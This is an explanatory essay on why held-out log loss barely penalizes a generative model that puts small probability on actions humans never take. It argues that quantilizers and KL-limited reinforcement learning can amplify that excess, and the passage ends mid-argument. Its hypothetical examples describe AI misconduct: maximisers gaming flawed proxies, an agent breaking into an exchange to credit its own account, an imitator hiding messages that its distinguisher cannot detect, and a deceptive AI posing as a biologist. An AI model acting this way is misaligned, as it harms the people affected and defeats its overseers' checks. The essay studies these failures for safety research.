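# Why held-out log-likelihood rarely detects a generative model's overestimated rare probabilities

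## What does held-out log-likelihood measure, and what does a quantilizer need?

A generative model of human behaviour is a program that learns from a record of what people did in various situations and gives a probability to every action a person might take in a new one. In a language model, the best-known example, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next word. Developers usually judge such a model by its held-out log-likelihood, where higher is better. To compute it, they set aside part of the record before training, then average the logarithms of the probabilities that the trained model gives to the actions in that part.

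Placing a little probability on actions that people never take hardly changes this average. This error is harmless for most uses, because a program that only samples from the model will seldom produce those actions. It becomes serious when a program searches the model's output for whatever scores highest on some goal. The quantilizer, a design from AI safety research, does a limited version of this search, and the argument for its safety holds only if the model does not give rare actions too much probability.

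### Log loss on held-out actions

Let P be the human distribution, the true probabilities with which people take each action in a given situation, and let M be the model's imitation of it. When a person takes action x, the log loss of M is −ln M(x), measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. The loss is 0 if M gave x probability 1, 0.69 nats if it gave 0.5, 4.6 nats if it gave 0.01, and infinite if it gave 0. The loss depends only on the probability M gave to x, so it isn't affected by how M divided the remaining probability among the other actions.

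Held-out log-likelihood is the average of these losses with the sign reversed. As the held-out set grows, the average loss approaches the expected log loss, which is the sum over all x of P(x) × (−ln M(x)). Each action therefore counts in proportion to how often people take it.

Take a shop clerk who answers complaints in one of three ways, and a model that expects too few refunds and too many refusals.

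| Action | P | M | Log loss if it occurs, −ln M | P × ln(P/M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5108 | +0.1079 |
| Replace | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.6094 | 0 |
| Refuse | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.6094 | −0.0693 |

The expected log loss is 0.7 × 0.5108 + 0.2 × 1.6094 + 0.1 × 1.6094 = 0.8404 nats. A perfect model, with M equal to P, would still have an expected loss of 0.8018 nats, because the clerk is not wholly predictable. This is the entropy of P, the part of the loss that no model can avoid. The difference, 0.0386 nats, is the sum of the last column and is called the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(P||M).

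The split holds for any P and M. For each action, −ln M(x) equals −ln P(x) plus ln(P(x)/M(x)), and averaging both terms over human actions gives

expected log loss = entropy of P + KL(P||M).

KL(P||M) is never negative, and it is zero only when M equals P, so log loss is a proper scoring rule. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) calls a penalty rule proper if no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher one. Some plausible rules are not proper. Suppose a forecaster's reward equals the probability she gave to the actual outcome. An honest forecast for the clerk would have an average reward of 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54, while a forecast of certain refund would average 0.7, so she would do better by exaggerating.

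Under any proper scoring rule, a forecast's expected loss splits into an unavoidable part and a regret, which is the expected score lost by not forecasting the truth. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) note in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that for the logarithmic score these two parts are Shannon's entropy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Models are commonly trained by minimising average log loss on the training data, which is the classical method of maximum likelihood, so training and testing often use the same quantity.

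Strict propriety guarantees that the true distribution gets the best expected score, but it doesn't determine how imperfect forecasts rank, and every trained model is imperfect. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper rules can order the same pair of flawed forecasters differently even with unlimited data, and they conclude that the choice of rule should depend on the application. So although log loss is proper, whether it is a good test of M for a particular use depends on which errors that use can tolerate.

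### The quantilizer and its cost guarantee

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, a paper for a 2016 workshop on AI, ethics and society. Taylor was then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which announced the paper in *New paper* (2015). The announcement illustrates the problem with maximisers using a program whose only goal is to win money on the stock market. The program always takes the action with the highest expected winnings, even if that action would crash the market. Its goal is a proxy utility, an imperfect score that omits things its operators care about. The harder a program maximises such a score, the more likely it is to choose an action where the omission matters.

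To limit the search, a quantilizer needs a fraction q between 0 and 1 and a base distribution over actions, which could, for example, weight each action by how likely a human is to take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by proxy utility, keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up a share q of the base probability, and samples one of them in proportion to its base probability. With q = 1, it imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximiser restricted to actions with nonzero base probability.

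The actions in the top slice have total base probability q, so the quantilizer divides their probabilities by q to make them sum to 1. If an action straddles the edge of the slice, only the part of its probability inside the slice counts, and actions below the slice get probability zero. This rescaling guarantees that the quantilizer chooses no action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does.

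Let c(a) be any cost of action a that the proxy utility leaves out, with c(a) zero or positive. The expected cost is the sum of each action's probability times its cost. Since no probability has grown by more than a factor of 1/q, neither has the expected cost. The scheme is attractive because this bound holds even if the operators know nothing about what they forgot.

Suppose that human traders rig the market in one decision out of 100,000, that each instance does £1 million of damage which the profit figures omit, and that nothing else they do has a hidden cost. The expected hidden cost of imitating them is £10 per decision. Suppose also that rigging the market is the most profitable action. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 samples from the most profitable hundredth of the human distribution, which contains rigging, with probability 0.00001, and other very profitable trades, with total probability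 0.00999. Dividing by 0.01 gives probabilities of 0.001 and 0.999. The expected hidden cost is then £1,000 per decision, 100 times that of the human traders, which is the most the guarantee allows. A maximiser would rig the market every time, at £1 million per decision. If rigging were only moderately profitable and fell outside the top hundredth, the quantilizer would never choose it.

Among strategies that keep expected harm within the same limit, the quantilizer also achieves the highest expected proxy utility. If no action's probability may exceed 1/q times its base probability, the optimal strategy gives the top-scoring actions the maximum probability allowed until the total reaches 1, and this is what a quantilizer does.

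The guarantee is relative to the base distribution, so it is only as good as that distribution. MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and in settings where quite ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. The guarantee also requires hidden costs to be zero or positive. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, relaxes this requirement a little by letting the omitted part of an action's value be positive up to a fixed ceiling. Carey shows that if this part has neither a ceiling nor a floor, only plain imitation of the base distribution keeps a guarantee.

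### When a model stands in for people

The traders' example assumed that the quantilizer could sample from P itself. In practice nobody can write P down, and we have only a finite record of actions that people took. The obvious remedy, which the online post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes, is to train a generative model M on human actions and use it as the base distribution. The post also gives a simple way to quantilize, which is to draw many samples from M and return the one that scores best. With 100 samples, the result is close to a quantilizer with q = 0.01, and a similar limit applies. The method can return an action only if it is among the samples, and the chance of that is at most 100 times the action's probability under M.

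Every probability in that argument comes from M. The quantilizer chooses no action more than 1/q times as often as M would, and its expected cost is at most 1/q times that of sampling from M. Any guarantee relative to human behavior requires another assumption about how M compares with P.

Carey names this gap as one of two sources of error in experiments, along with the fact that a trained quantilizer only approximates the distribution it should follow. The experiments used three simulated tasks with recorded human attempts: a car between two hills (901 attempts), a hopping robot (3,835) and a pinball game (380). For each task, Carey trained quantilizers, which were neural networks that imitated the demonstrations scoring best on a flawed proxy, and compared them with a maximiser of the proxy and an imitator of all the demonstrations. The maximiser exploited the flaw in all three tasks,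 and the quantilizers outperformed it on the true objective. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 was clearly better than the plain imitator at hopping, but the quantilizers were somewhat worse than the imitator in the other two tasks. Pinball was the only task with a theoretical guarantee, yet quantilizing worked best in the hopping task. Because the experiments compared final scores, they cannot show how much of the shortfall came from errors in the learned distribution.

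A model M can overestimate or underestimate an action's probability, and the two errors have quite different consequences. If M underestimates an action, the quantilizer will choose it too rarely. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* describes a case in which a person and an AI system can both solve Sudoku puzzles, but by different methods, so the system's model of the person mostly produces wrong grids. A quantilizer that uses this model as its base will probably fail to solve the puzzle, because the model gives correct solutions so little probability. This makes the system less useful to its operators, but an underestimate does not by itself make an action more dangerous, since it only lowers the limit on how often the quantilizer can choose that action.

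An overestimate raises the limit. If M gives an action ten times the probability that people do, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may take it a thousand times as often as people do. If people never take the action, no multiple of their rate bounds the quantilizer's. Carey restates Taylor's result that once a strategy gives positive probability to an action outside the support of the demonstrations, some hidden costs consistent with the demonstrations make its performance arbitrarily bad. A quantilizer therefore needs an upper limit on the ratio M(a)/P(a), especially for actions with high proxy utility. It doesn't need a lower limit to be safe, though without one it may sometimes be useless.

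Log loss is most sensitive to underestimated probabilities. It becomes infinite if M gives zero probability to something people do, and it contains no term for something they never do. In the clerk's table, the model gives refusals twice their true probability, and their entry in the last column is negative because the overestimate lowers the loss on days when the clerk refuses. The loss rises on refund days, because the extra 0.1 was taken from the probability of refunds. Excess mass (ε), the total probability that M places on actions people never or almost never take, raises the loss only in this indirect way, by roughly ε when the model is otherwise accurate.

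AI safety researchers noticed early that log-probability scoring is an incomplete measure. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues asked for a measurable objective on which a system scores better the better it imitates a human. One candidate was adversarial training, in which a second system, the distinguisher, tries to tell the imitator's answers from a person's, and the imitator learns to fool it. The method depends on the distinguisher's ability. Taylor and colleagues warned that if the distinguisher understands grammar but not content, the imitator will learn to produce grammatical answers rather than correct ones.

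An undated page on Arbital, a website that carried explanations of AI alignment, compares this method with log-probability scoring, which it calls retrodiction. The page, *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, again uses Sudoku. If people always solve the puzzles and the imitator cannot, a distinguisher can expose the imitator just by checking its grids. With log-probability scoring, according to the page, it is hard to tell when a model performs badly "in an absolute sense". This is because held-out loss gives only the sum of entropy and divergence. The clerk's flawed model had an expected log loss of 0.84 nats, but a perfect model of a slightly less predictable clerk, who refunds, replaces and refuses in 67, 22 and 11 per cent of cases, would have the same loss. Unless we know the entropy of P, which we don't for complex human behaviour, the loss can show that one model is better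 than another but not how far either is from the people it imitates.

Arbital gives log-probability scoring one clear advantage over adversarial training, which might produce an imitator whose photographs contain hidden messages that the distinguisher cannot detect. Scoring the model on the probability it assigns to the human's actual photographs avoids this problem. This is right if all of the model's photographs contain hidden messages, because the model would then assign very little probability to the human's own photographs. But if only one in a thousand does, and the model otherwise imitates perfectly, it still assigns the human's photographs 99.9 per cent of their proper probability, and its held-out score barely changes.

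## How much does log loss charge for probability on actions humans never take?

Suppose a model imitates a human photographer perfectly, except that it hides a message in one photograph out of a thousand. Its held-out log loss is 0.001 nats per photograph higher than a perfect imitator's. The increase is the same for any model that puts a thousandth of its probability on actions humans never take and otherwise imitates them perfectly, whether it produces photographs, sentences or trades.

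### Excess outside the support

Let R be any distribution over actions that people never take, and suppose that

M = (1 − ε)P + εR.

Sampling from this M amounts to copying a person with probability 1 − ε and drawing from R otherwise. The held-out actions all come from people, so R gives each of them probability zero, and M(x) = (1 − ε)P(x) for every action x in the test. The log loss is therefore

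−ln M(x) = −ln P(x) − ln(1 − ε).

A perfect model would have the first term as its loss. The second term is the same for every x, so averaging over human actions leaves it unchanged, and

KL(P||M) = −ln(1 − ε) = ε + ε²/2 + ε³/3 + …

For small ε this is about ε nats.

| Excess mass ε | Cost per demonstration, −ln(1 − ε), in nats |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| 0.001 | 0.0010005 |
| 0.01 | 0.01005 |
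| 0.1 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.99 | 4.605 |

*Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, a survey by van Erven and Harremoës (2012), includes this formula as a worked example. If P is a distribution Q conditioned on an event A, the divergence of P from Q is −ln Q(A). Here Q is M, and A is the support of P, to which M gives probability 1 − ε. The result holds for all Rényi divergences, which weight the ratio P(x)/M(x) in different ways and include forward KL and the logarithm of the largest ratio. They all equal −ln(1 − ε) in this case because the ratio is 1/(1 − ε) at every action people take, so weighting the human actions differently gives no further information about R.

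Suppose a model of the shop clerk has ε = 0.001 and puts all of it on posting a customer's card number on the internet, which the clerk would never do. The model shrinks the other three probabilities in proportion, to 0.6993 for refunds, 0.1998 for replacements and 0.0999 for refusals. Its expected log loss is 0.8028 nats, against 0.8018 for a perfect model. The loss would also be 0.8028 if the model had put the 0.001 on wishing the customer a happy birthday, which this clerk also never does. The formula for the loss does not include the distribution R, so the loss is the same whether the excess is on one action or a million, and whether those actions are harmless or disastrous.

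Log loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the action that occurred, so the loss is the same however the model divides the remaining probability among the other actions. Neyman (2024) notes in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* that log loss and its rescaled versions are the only proper scoring rules with this property.

Random variation in a finite test set may hide a difference of 0.001 nats, which is also small compared with the loss from ordinary errors. The earlier model of the clerk, with too few refunds and too many refusals, had a divergence of 0.0386 nats. An otherwise perfect model would have to put 3.8 per cent of its probability on actions humans never take to do as badly. A developer choosing by held-out score would therefore prefer a model that occasionally posts card numbers to the earlier model, and by a wide margin.

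Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, reach the same conclusion by examining the divergence at each point. Where the data probability P(x) is near zero but the model probability M(x) is not, the term P(x) ln(P(x)/M(x)) goes to zero, so maximum likelihood puts an "extremely low cost" on fake-looking samples. There is still some penalty because the probability given to these samples is taken from things people do, as with the overestimated refusals.

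The size of a demonstration also matters. For a language model, a demonstration might be an answer of 1,000 words. If the model puts 0.001 of its probability on whole answers that no person would write, its log loss rises by 0.001 nats per answer, or a millionth of a nat per word. If it instead puts 0.001 on impossible words at every step, its loss rises by about 1 nat per answer, and 63 per cent of its answers will contain at least one such word. An increase of 0.001 nats per word therefore allows far more strange behaviour than the same increase per answer. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that a language model's loss per token (a word or piece of a word) can be modest while its divergence over whole sequences grows with their length.

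### Actions that people take very rarely

Few actions are strictly impossible for a person. Suppose that people take some action with probability p, that M gives it probability m, and that M has all the other actions in the right proportions. Then the divergence depends only on p and m:

KL(P||M) = p ln(p/m) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − m)).

When p = 0, this equals −ln(1 − m), the earlier result. We now compare a model that forecasts 10⁻⁵ for an action whose true probability is 10⁻⁹ with one that forecasts 10⁻⁹ for an action whose true probability is 10⁻⁵.

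| | Overestimate | Underestimate |
|---|---|---|
| True probability p | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Model's probability m | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Term for the rare action | −0.0009 × 10⁻⁵ | +9.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Term for everything else | +1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | −1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| KL(P\|\|M), in nats | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.2 × 10⁻⁵ |

The overestimate raises the average log loss by almost exactly as much as it would if people never took the action. Whether people take it once in a billion decisions or never, nearly all of the increase comes from the probability missing elsewhere. The underestimate raises the average loss more. When the action does occur, the model's loss is 20.7 nats instead of 11.5, an increase of 9.2. But the action occurs only once in 100,000 decisions, and the loss is slightly lower on the other 99,999 because the model has slightly more probability to spread over them.

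The same calculation works for any error factor k. Let a be the larger of the two probabilities and a/k the smaller, with both small. Forecasting a when the truth is a/k raises expected log loss by about a × (1 − (1 + ln k)/k), which approaches a as k grows. Forecasting a/k when the truth is a raises it by about a × (ln k − 1 + 1/k). For large k, the second increase is about ln k − 1 times the first.

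| Error factor k | Cost of underestimate ÷ cost of overestimate | ln k − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | −0.3 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 12.8 |

The approximation is useless for small errors but good for errors of about a factor of 100 or more. The asymmetry it shows is real but modest for errors that large. Even at a factor of a million, the underestimate adds only about thirteen times as much log loss as the overestimate.

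This comparison swaps truth and forecast, so its two cases concern actions that people take at different rates. For a single action with true probability 10⁻⁹, overestimating that probability 10,000-fold raises expected log loss by 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ nats, while underestimating it 10,000-fold raises the loss by only 8.2 × 10⁻⁹ nats, about 1,200 times less. Log loss therefore does not always penalize overestimates less than underestimates. A quantilizer's safety depends on the ratio m/p, where m is the probability the model gives to the action and p is the true probability, but an overestimate raises expected log loss by about m, however large that ratio is.

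### How heavy is the heavy penalty?

Descriptions of log loss usually stress how heavily it penalizes forecasts near zero. Neyman writes that the log score "harshly penalizes" a forecaster who gave the actual outcome an extremely low probability. *Tracking Changing Probabilities via Dynamic Learners* (2024), on predicting a stream of items whose frequencies change, notes that the loss can explode when the predictor meets an item it has not seen before. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) warns anyone scored by this rule against rounding a small probability down to zero, and concludes that they must specify the tails of a distribution accurately.

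All of this is correct for a probability of zero, and a model can easily give zero probability to something that people do. Chen and colleagues use the simplest case, an event that either happens or doesn't, and a model that copies its frequency in the data. If the event happens on average once in 10,000 decisions and the record contains 10,000 decisions, there is a 37 per cent chance that the event never appears in the record, in which case the model will give it probability zero.

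If the model gives a rare action any probability above zero, however, the penalty is large only when that action occurs, so the average over a test set can still be small. Consider again an action that people take once in 100,000 decisions. A model that gave it a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ would lose 0.0022 nats per decision on average, about as much as a model with 0.2 per cent of excess mass. The average is small because the logarithm turns an error of 95 orders of magnitude into a loss of about 219 nats, which is then multiplied by the action's frequency of 0.00001.

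The advice to specify tails accurately also needs a qualification, because log loss mainly penalizes tail probabilities that are too low. A forecaster can rule out an infinite loss by spreading a small total probability ε over all outcomes, which adds about ε nats to the loss. *Tracking Changing Probabilities via Dynamic Learners* uses a similar safeguard in its scoring, where a minimum probability for new items keeps the loss finite. If a model assigns such a minimum to actions people never take, that probability is excess mass.

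Chen and colleagues prove a bound that makes the one-sidedness precise. They study best-of-N sampling, which works like the sampling version of a quantilizer, with a reward in place of the proxy utility. Their central quantity, the coverage profile, is the probability that a demonstration drawn from P is one that M underestimates by a factor of N or more. They show that, for N above e (about 2.7), this probability is at most

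KL(P||M) / (ln N − 1).

The denominator is again ln k − 1. In the example where M underestimates an action's probability 10,000-fold, giving it 10⁻⁹ instead of the true 10⁻⁵, dividing the divergence of 8.2 × 10⁻⁵ by 8.2 gives a limit of 10⁻⁵. The limit almost exactly matches the action's true probability, and Chen and colleagues note that the bound cannot be improved for a worst-case pair of distributions.

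A low held-out loss, if it reflects a low divergence, is therefore good evidence that the model covers most of what people do. This matters to Chen and colleagues because best-of-N can find a good answer only if the model gives good answers enough probability. They assume that the reward correctly identifies success, so excess probability on bad answers mostly just wastes samples, because the reward rejects them. With a proxy utility, the bad answers may score highest. The coverage profile doesn't reveal this problem either. In the running example, M underestimates the probability of every human action by a factor of only 1.001, so its coverage is nearly perfect.

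### When two forecasts miss by the same amount

So far we have measured errors as ratios, but they can also be measured in percentage points. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2012) considers an event with two outcomes, one likelier than the other, and two forecasts that miss by the same number of percentage points in opposite directions. It proves that the forecast that overstates the rarer outcome always has the better expected log score. That forecast also has higher entropy, meaning that it expresses more uncertainty. The Brier score, which is based on squared errors, rates the two forecasts equally.

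Suppose the rarer outcome has probability 0.01. Forecasts of 0.019 and 0.001 are both off by 0.009, but the first raises expected log loss by 0.0026 nats and the second by 0.0141, more than five times as much. Machete also shows that a larger overstatement can score better than a smaller understatement. A forecast of 0.004 is off by only 0.006, but it raises the loss by 0.0032 nats, more than the forecast of 0.019 does.

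Machete describes this as a reward for erring on the side of caution, which is fair for a weather forecaster, because overconfidence is the more embarrassing fault. For a base distribution, caution means the opposite, since it is safer to underestimate the probability of a dangerous action than to overestimate it. The proposition is also weaker evidence about quantilizers than it first appears, because it covers only overestimates of less than a factor of two. A forecast probability cannot fall below zero, so γ must be smaller than the rarer outcome's probability. The errors that threaten a quantilizer's guarantee can be factors of thousands, and the two-outcome formula is the better guide to those.

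### A model that is 99 per cent noise

Nothing in the derivation requires ε to be small. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, retell an argument by van den Oord and Dambre that takes it to an extreme. Let p be an excellent model of images and q a terrible one, such as random static, and build the mixture

0.01p(x) + 0.99q(x).

About 99% of samples from this mixture are static. But the mixture gives every real image x a probability of at least 0.01p(x), so its log-likelihood is at least ln p(x) − ln 100. The mixture therefore loses at most 4.61 nats per image compared with p, the same figure as in the last row of the table of losses. The loss is slightly smaller if the static component also gives real images some probability.

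Whether a penalty of 4.61 nats is large depends on how much the score varies for other reasons. It would be obvious for the clerk, whose total entropy is 0.80 nats. But an image's log-likelihood is a sum over all its pixels, so it grows with their number, while the penalty stays at ln 100, or 4.61 nats. Theis and colleagues cite CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, on which different models' scores can differ by thousands of nats. Spread over the 1,024 pixels of one photograph, the penalty for a model that almost always produces static is 0.0045 nats per pixel. Such a model could still score far higher than a mediocre model of photographs if the small remaining part of it is a good one.

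Theis and colleagues point out that the mixture would still work well in many applications, and they don't conclude that log-likelihood is a bad measure. If someone gives the mixture a damaged photograph and asks for the missing part, the answer comes almost wholly from p, because the visible part is far more likely under p than under q. If it is 20 nats more likely under p, the noise has a weight of only about two in ten million in the answer. The same holds for denoising or classifying images, because the user again supplies real data, and conditioning on it almost entirely removes the noise component.

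This is a good defence of log-likelihood for those uses, but it does not extend to quantilizers. A quantilizer samples whole actions from M rather than using M to complete an action that a person took, so the foreign component keeps its full share of the probability. The ranking by proxy utility then determines which samples are kept. With the noise mixture, nearly every sample would be static, and a developer would notice at once. With ε = 0.001 and plausible-looking actions, a casual look at the samples would usually reveal nothing wrong.

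### What a small divergence rules out

There is something to be said on the other side. Excess mass is cheap under log loss, but it always has a price. Let S be any set of actions that people never take, so that P(S) = 0, and let M′ be the distribution M would become if we deleted S and rescaled the rest to sum to 1. Then M(x) = (1 − M(S)) × M′(x) for every human action, and

KL(P||M) = KL(P||M′) − ln(1 − M(S)).

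The first term on the right is never negative, so KL(P||M) is at least −ln(1 − M(S)), however M distributes the remaining probability. The bound also follows from two facts in the survey by van Erven and Harremoës. The Rényi divergence of order 0 is minus the logarithm of the probability that M gives to the support of P, and Rényi divergences never decrease as the order rises to 1, where they become KL. If the 0.001 in the clerk's model comes entirely from refusals, for example, the added log loss rises slightly, from 0.0010005 to 0.0010050 nats.

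The inequality also implies that the excess, M(S), is at most 1 − e^(−KL), so the table can be read from right to left. A model known to be within 0.001 nats of P puts at most 0.1 per cent of its probability on actions humans never take, and one known to be within 0.00001 nats puts at most 0.001 per cent. At 1 nat the limit is a loose 63 per cent. But a large divergence does not imply any excess. Arjovsky and Bottou describe cases in which the divergence is infinite although the model's pictures might look very good.

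For actions that people take rarely, the two-outcome formula gives a similar limit on M(S), because grouping actions together never increases the divergence. The limit keeps M(S) small, but M(S) can still be many times the human rate. If KL(P||M) is 0.001 nats and people take the actions in S once in 100,000 decisions, M(S) can be as high as 0.00106, or 106 times the human rate. If people take them once in a billion decisions, M(S) can still be about 0.001, a million times the human rate. To rule out even a doubling of that one-in-a-billion probability, we would need to know that the divergence is below 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats.

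We would also need to know the divergence, and calculating it from held-out loss requires the entropy of P. Chen and colleagues mention one exception, in which the demonstrator is itself a neural network whose probabilities the developer can read. For human demonstrators, the expected log loss is still an upper limit on the divergence, since entropy over discrete actions is never negative, but the limit is loose. From the flawed clerk model's loss of 0.84 nats, we could conclude only that its excess mass was below 57 per cent.

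Log loss is averaged over situations as well as actions. Suppose one situation in a thousand is unfamiliar, and in it the model puts half its probability on things no person would do. This adds 0.69 nats to the loss in that situation, but only 0.0007 nats to the average. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) gives a reason to expect this pattern from a Bayesian imitator, which averages over the possible demonstrators compatible with its data. In a novel setting these demonstrators disagree, so the imitator must give meaningful probability to many actions the real demonstrator would never take, even if its overall divergence from the demonstrator is small. If the held-out set contains no unfamiliar situations, the excess probability in them does not affect the score at all.

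## How does a quantilizer turn a small excess into frequent behaviour?

Suppose the stock-trading quantilizer with q = 0.01 samples from a learned model M instead of from real traders. M imitates the traders perfectly, except that it gives probability 0.001 to breaking into the exchange's computers and crediting its own account, which no trader would do. M's held-out log loss is only 0.001 nats higher than a perfect model's. But the break-in earns more than any trade, so it ranks first, and the top hundredth of M's probability contains all of it. Dividing 0.001 by 0.01 gives 0.1, so the quantilizer breaks into the exchange in one decision out of ten.

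### The amplification

If the excess actions outrank everything people do, their share of the quantilizer's output is

min(1, ε/q).

| Excess mass ε | Share of output, q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.0001 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 100% | 100% |

The sampling version of a quantilizer takes excess actions less often than the exact version. With 1,000 samples and ε = 0.001, at least one sample is an excess action 63 per cent of the time, whereas the exact quantilizer with q = 0.001 takes an excess action 100 per cent of the time. With ε = 0.0001, the figures are 9.5 and 10 per cent.

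To keep the share of excess actions below a tolerated level δ, the operators need ε to be below δq. With q = 0.001 and δ = 1 per cent, ε must be below 0.00001. Since an excess of ε adds about ε nats to the log loss, they would have to know M's divergence from P to within about 0.00001 nats. The ordinary errors in the first model of the shop clerk added 0.0386 nats, nearly 4,000 times as much. The limit on ε also becomes stricter as q shrinks, and the quantilizer searches hardest and is most useful when q is small.

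The excess actions may not all rank at the top. If a fraction r of the excess falls inside the quantilizer's slice, its share of the output is εr/q. When excess actions score much as human actions do, r is about q, and they appear in the output about as often as in M. When they all score too low to enter the slice, r is zero and the quantilizer never chooses them. It is then equivalent to a quantilizer on P with the larger fraction q/(1 − ε), because it goes further down the human ranking to fill its slice. The same holds for the image model that produces static 99 per cent of the time. If the proxy utility ranks static below every real photograph, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 returns a photograph from the top tenth of the real ones.

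Much of a model's excess is probably of this harmless kind, since garbled sentences and pointless trades score badly on most measures, but the ranking selects for the exceptions. If only a twentieth of the excess scores well enough to enter the slice, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 built on a model with ε = 0.001 still produces those outputs 5 per cent of the time. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that as q shrinks and the quantilizer reaches further into a language model's unlikely outputs, it becomes more likely to find something non-human, such as the work of a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist. A commenter replies that the trade-off between filtering and safety matters less than whether the base distribution is safe. The ratio ε/q reflects both concerns, because it rises when q shrinks or when the base model's excess ε grows.

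### The cost bound with a learned base

Taylor's guarantee limits the quantilizer's expected hidden cost to 1/q times that of its base distribution. If the base is M, we need to know what sampling from M costs. Let C be the largest hidden cost that any action can have. M copies people with probability 1 − ε and does something else with probability ε, so its expected cost is at most the human cost plus Cε. The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most

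(expected human cost + C × ε) / q.

The human traders had an expected hidden cost of £10 per decision. If the break-in does £1 million of damage and nothing does more, the bound with q = 0.01 and ε = 0.001 is (£10 + £1,000)/0.01, or £101,000 per decision. With the true human distribution as its base, the same quantilizer had a bound of £1,000. Almost all of the increase in the bound is a real increase in expected cost in this example, because a break-in every tenth decision costs an average of £100,000 per decision. ε has to fall to 0.00001 before the excess adds no more to the bound than the traders' own misconduct does.

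If M also overestimates some things that people actually do, by a factor of at most γ, the human cost in the formula must be multiplied by γ. A large maximum ratio M/P can therefore weaken the bound even when M assigns no probability outside P's support.

The quantilizer's guarantee needs the ceiling C on cost only when the base is learned, because the quantilizer may then take actions outside the support of P, and the average human cost sets no limit on the cost of those actions. With P as the base, that average already accounts for the worst things people do. Another commenter on the forum post objects that the guarantee relies on hidden costs having an upper limit, which is correct only for a learned base. Someone replying doubts that useful limits exist.

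### Why direct imitation is less demanding

A program that samples from M without ranking anything has an expected cost of at most the human cost plus Cε. For the traders this bound is £1,010 per decision, still far above the human cost of £10. But sampling does not multiply the excess, so a sufficiently accurate imitation is safe enough, and log loss can support a guarantee of this kind.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove several in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* Behaviour cloning means training a program to predict an expert's recorded actions and then letting it act on its predictions. Their analysis covers cloning with log loss and measures error by the squared Hellinger distance, the sum over all x of (√P(x) − √M(x))², where x is now a whole episode of behaviour. An episode that people never produce adds M(x) to this sum, so the distance is at least as large as the excess mass.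 If the learner picks the best of a finite set of candidate policies, and the expert's own policy is in the set, the distance is at most

2 ln(number of candidates / failure probability) / number of recorded episodes.

For a million candidates, 100,000 episodes and a failure probability of 1 per cent, this comes to 0.00037.

Foster and colleagues then use the distance to bound how far the imitator's performance falls short of the expert's. If the expert is deterministic and the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and R, the shortfall is at most 4R times the distance. Earlier bounds had an additional factor for the number of steps in the episode, to allow for early mistakes that lead the imitator into situations it has never seen. In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with episode length, as expected from the new bound. For an expert who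 acts partly at random, as people do, the guarantee improves only with the square root of the number of episodes.

One of their lemmas applies to hidden costs. If these lie between 0 and C, the imitator's expected cost is at most twice the human cost plus C times the squared Hellinger distance. Quantilizing divides both terms of this bound by q, so the learner needs about 1/q times as many demonstrations for the same assurance about excess actions. With the million candidates above, about 3,700 episodes are enough to keep the excess below 1 per cent of a plain imitator's output, and about 3.7 million are enough for a quantilizer with q = 0.001.

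Both figures assume realizability, meaning that the expert's policy is among the candidates. When a neural network models human behaviour, nobody can check this assumption, and it is probably false.

### The same gap in reinforcement learning

Few developers use quantilizers, but many use a related method on language models. They take a base model trained to predict human text and use reinforcement learning to train an agent from it to earn a high reward, with a penalty or limit on KL(agent||base) to keep the agent close to the base model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, examines how much protection this constraint gives when the base model only approximates the people its designers trust.

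A quantilizer also satisfies a KL limit, because it multiplies no probability by more than 1/q and so its divergence from the base is at most ln(1/q). A limit of 10 nats corresponds to q = 1/22,026. The KL limit is looser than the quantilizer's because it restricts only the average logarithm of the ratio between the agent's probabilities and the base's. Under a 10-nat limit, an agent can raise an action's probability by much more than a factor of 22,026 if it takes that action only some of the time.

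In the paper's opening coin example, a trusted person never produces heads, while the base model and the agent each produce heads with probability 0.001. KL(agent||base) is then zero and KL(person||base) is 0.001 nats, but KL(agent||person) is infinite because the agent sometimes produces heads and the person never does. KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so two distributions can both be close to a third and still be infinitely far apart. Training on log loss controls KL(person||base) and the fine-tuning limit controls KL(agent||base), but neither controls KL(agent||person), the quantity that matters for safety.

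The coin shows that the failure is possible. The paper's main theorem gives a reason to expect it, in four steps:

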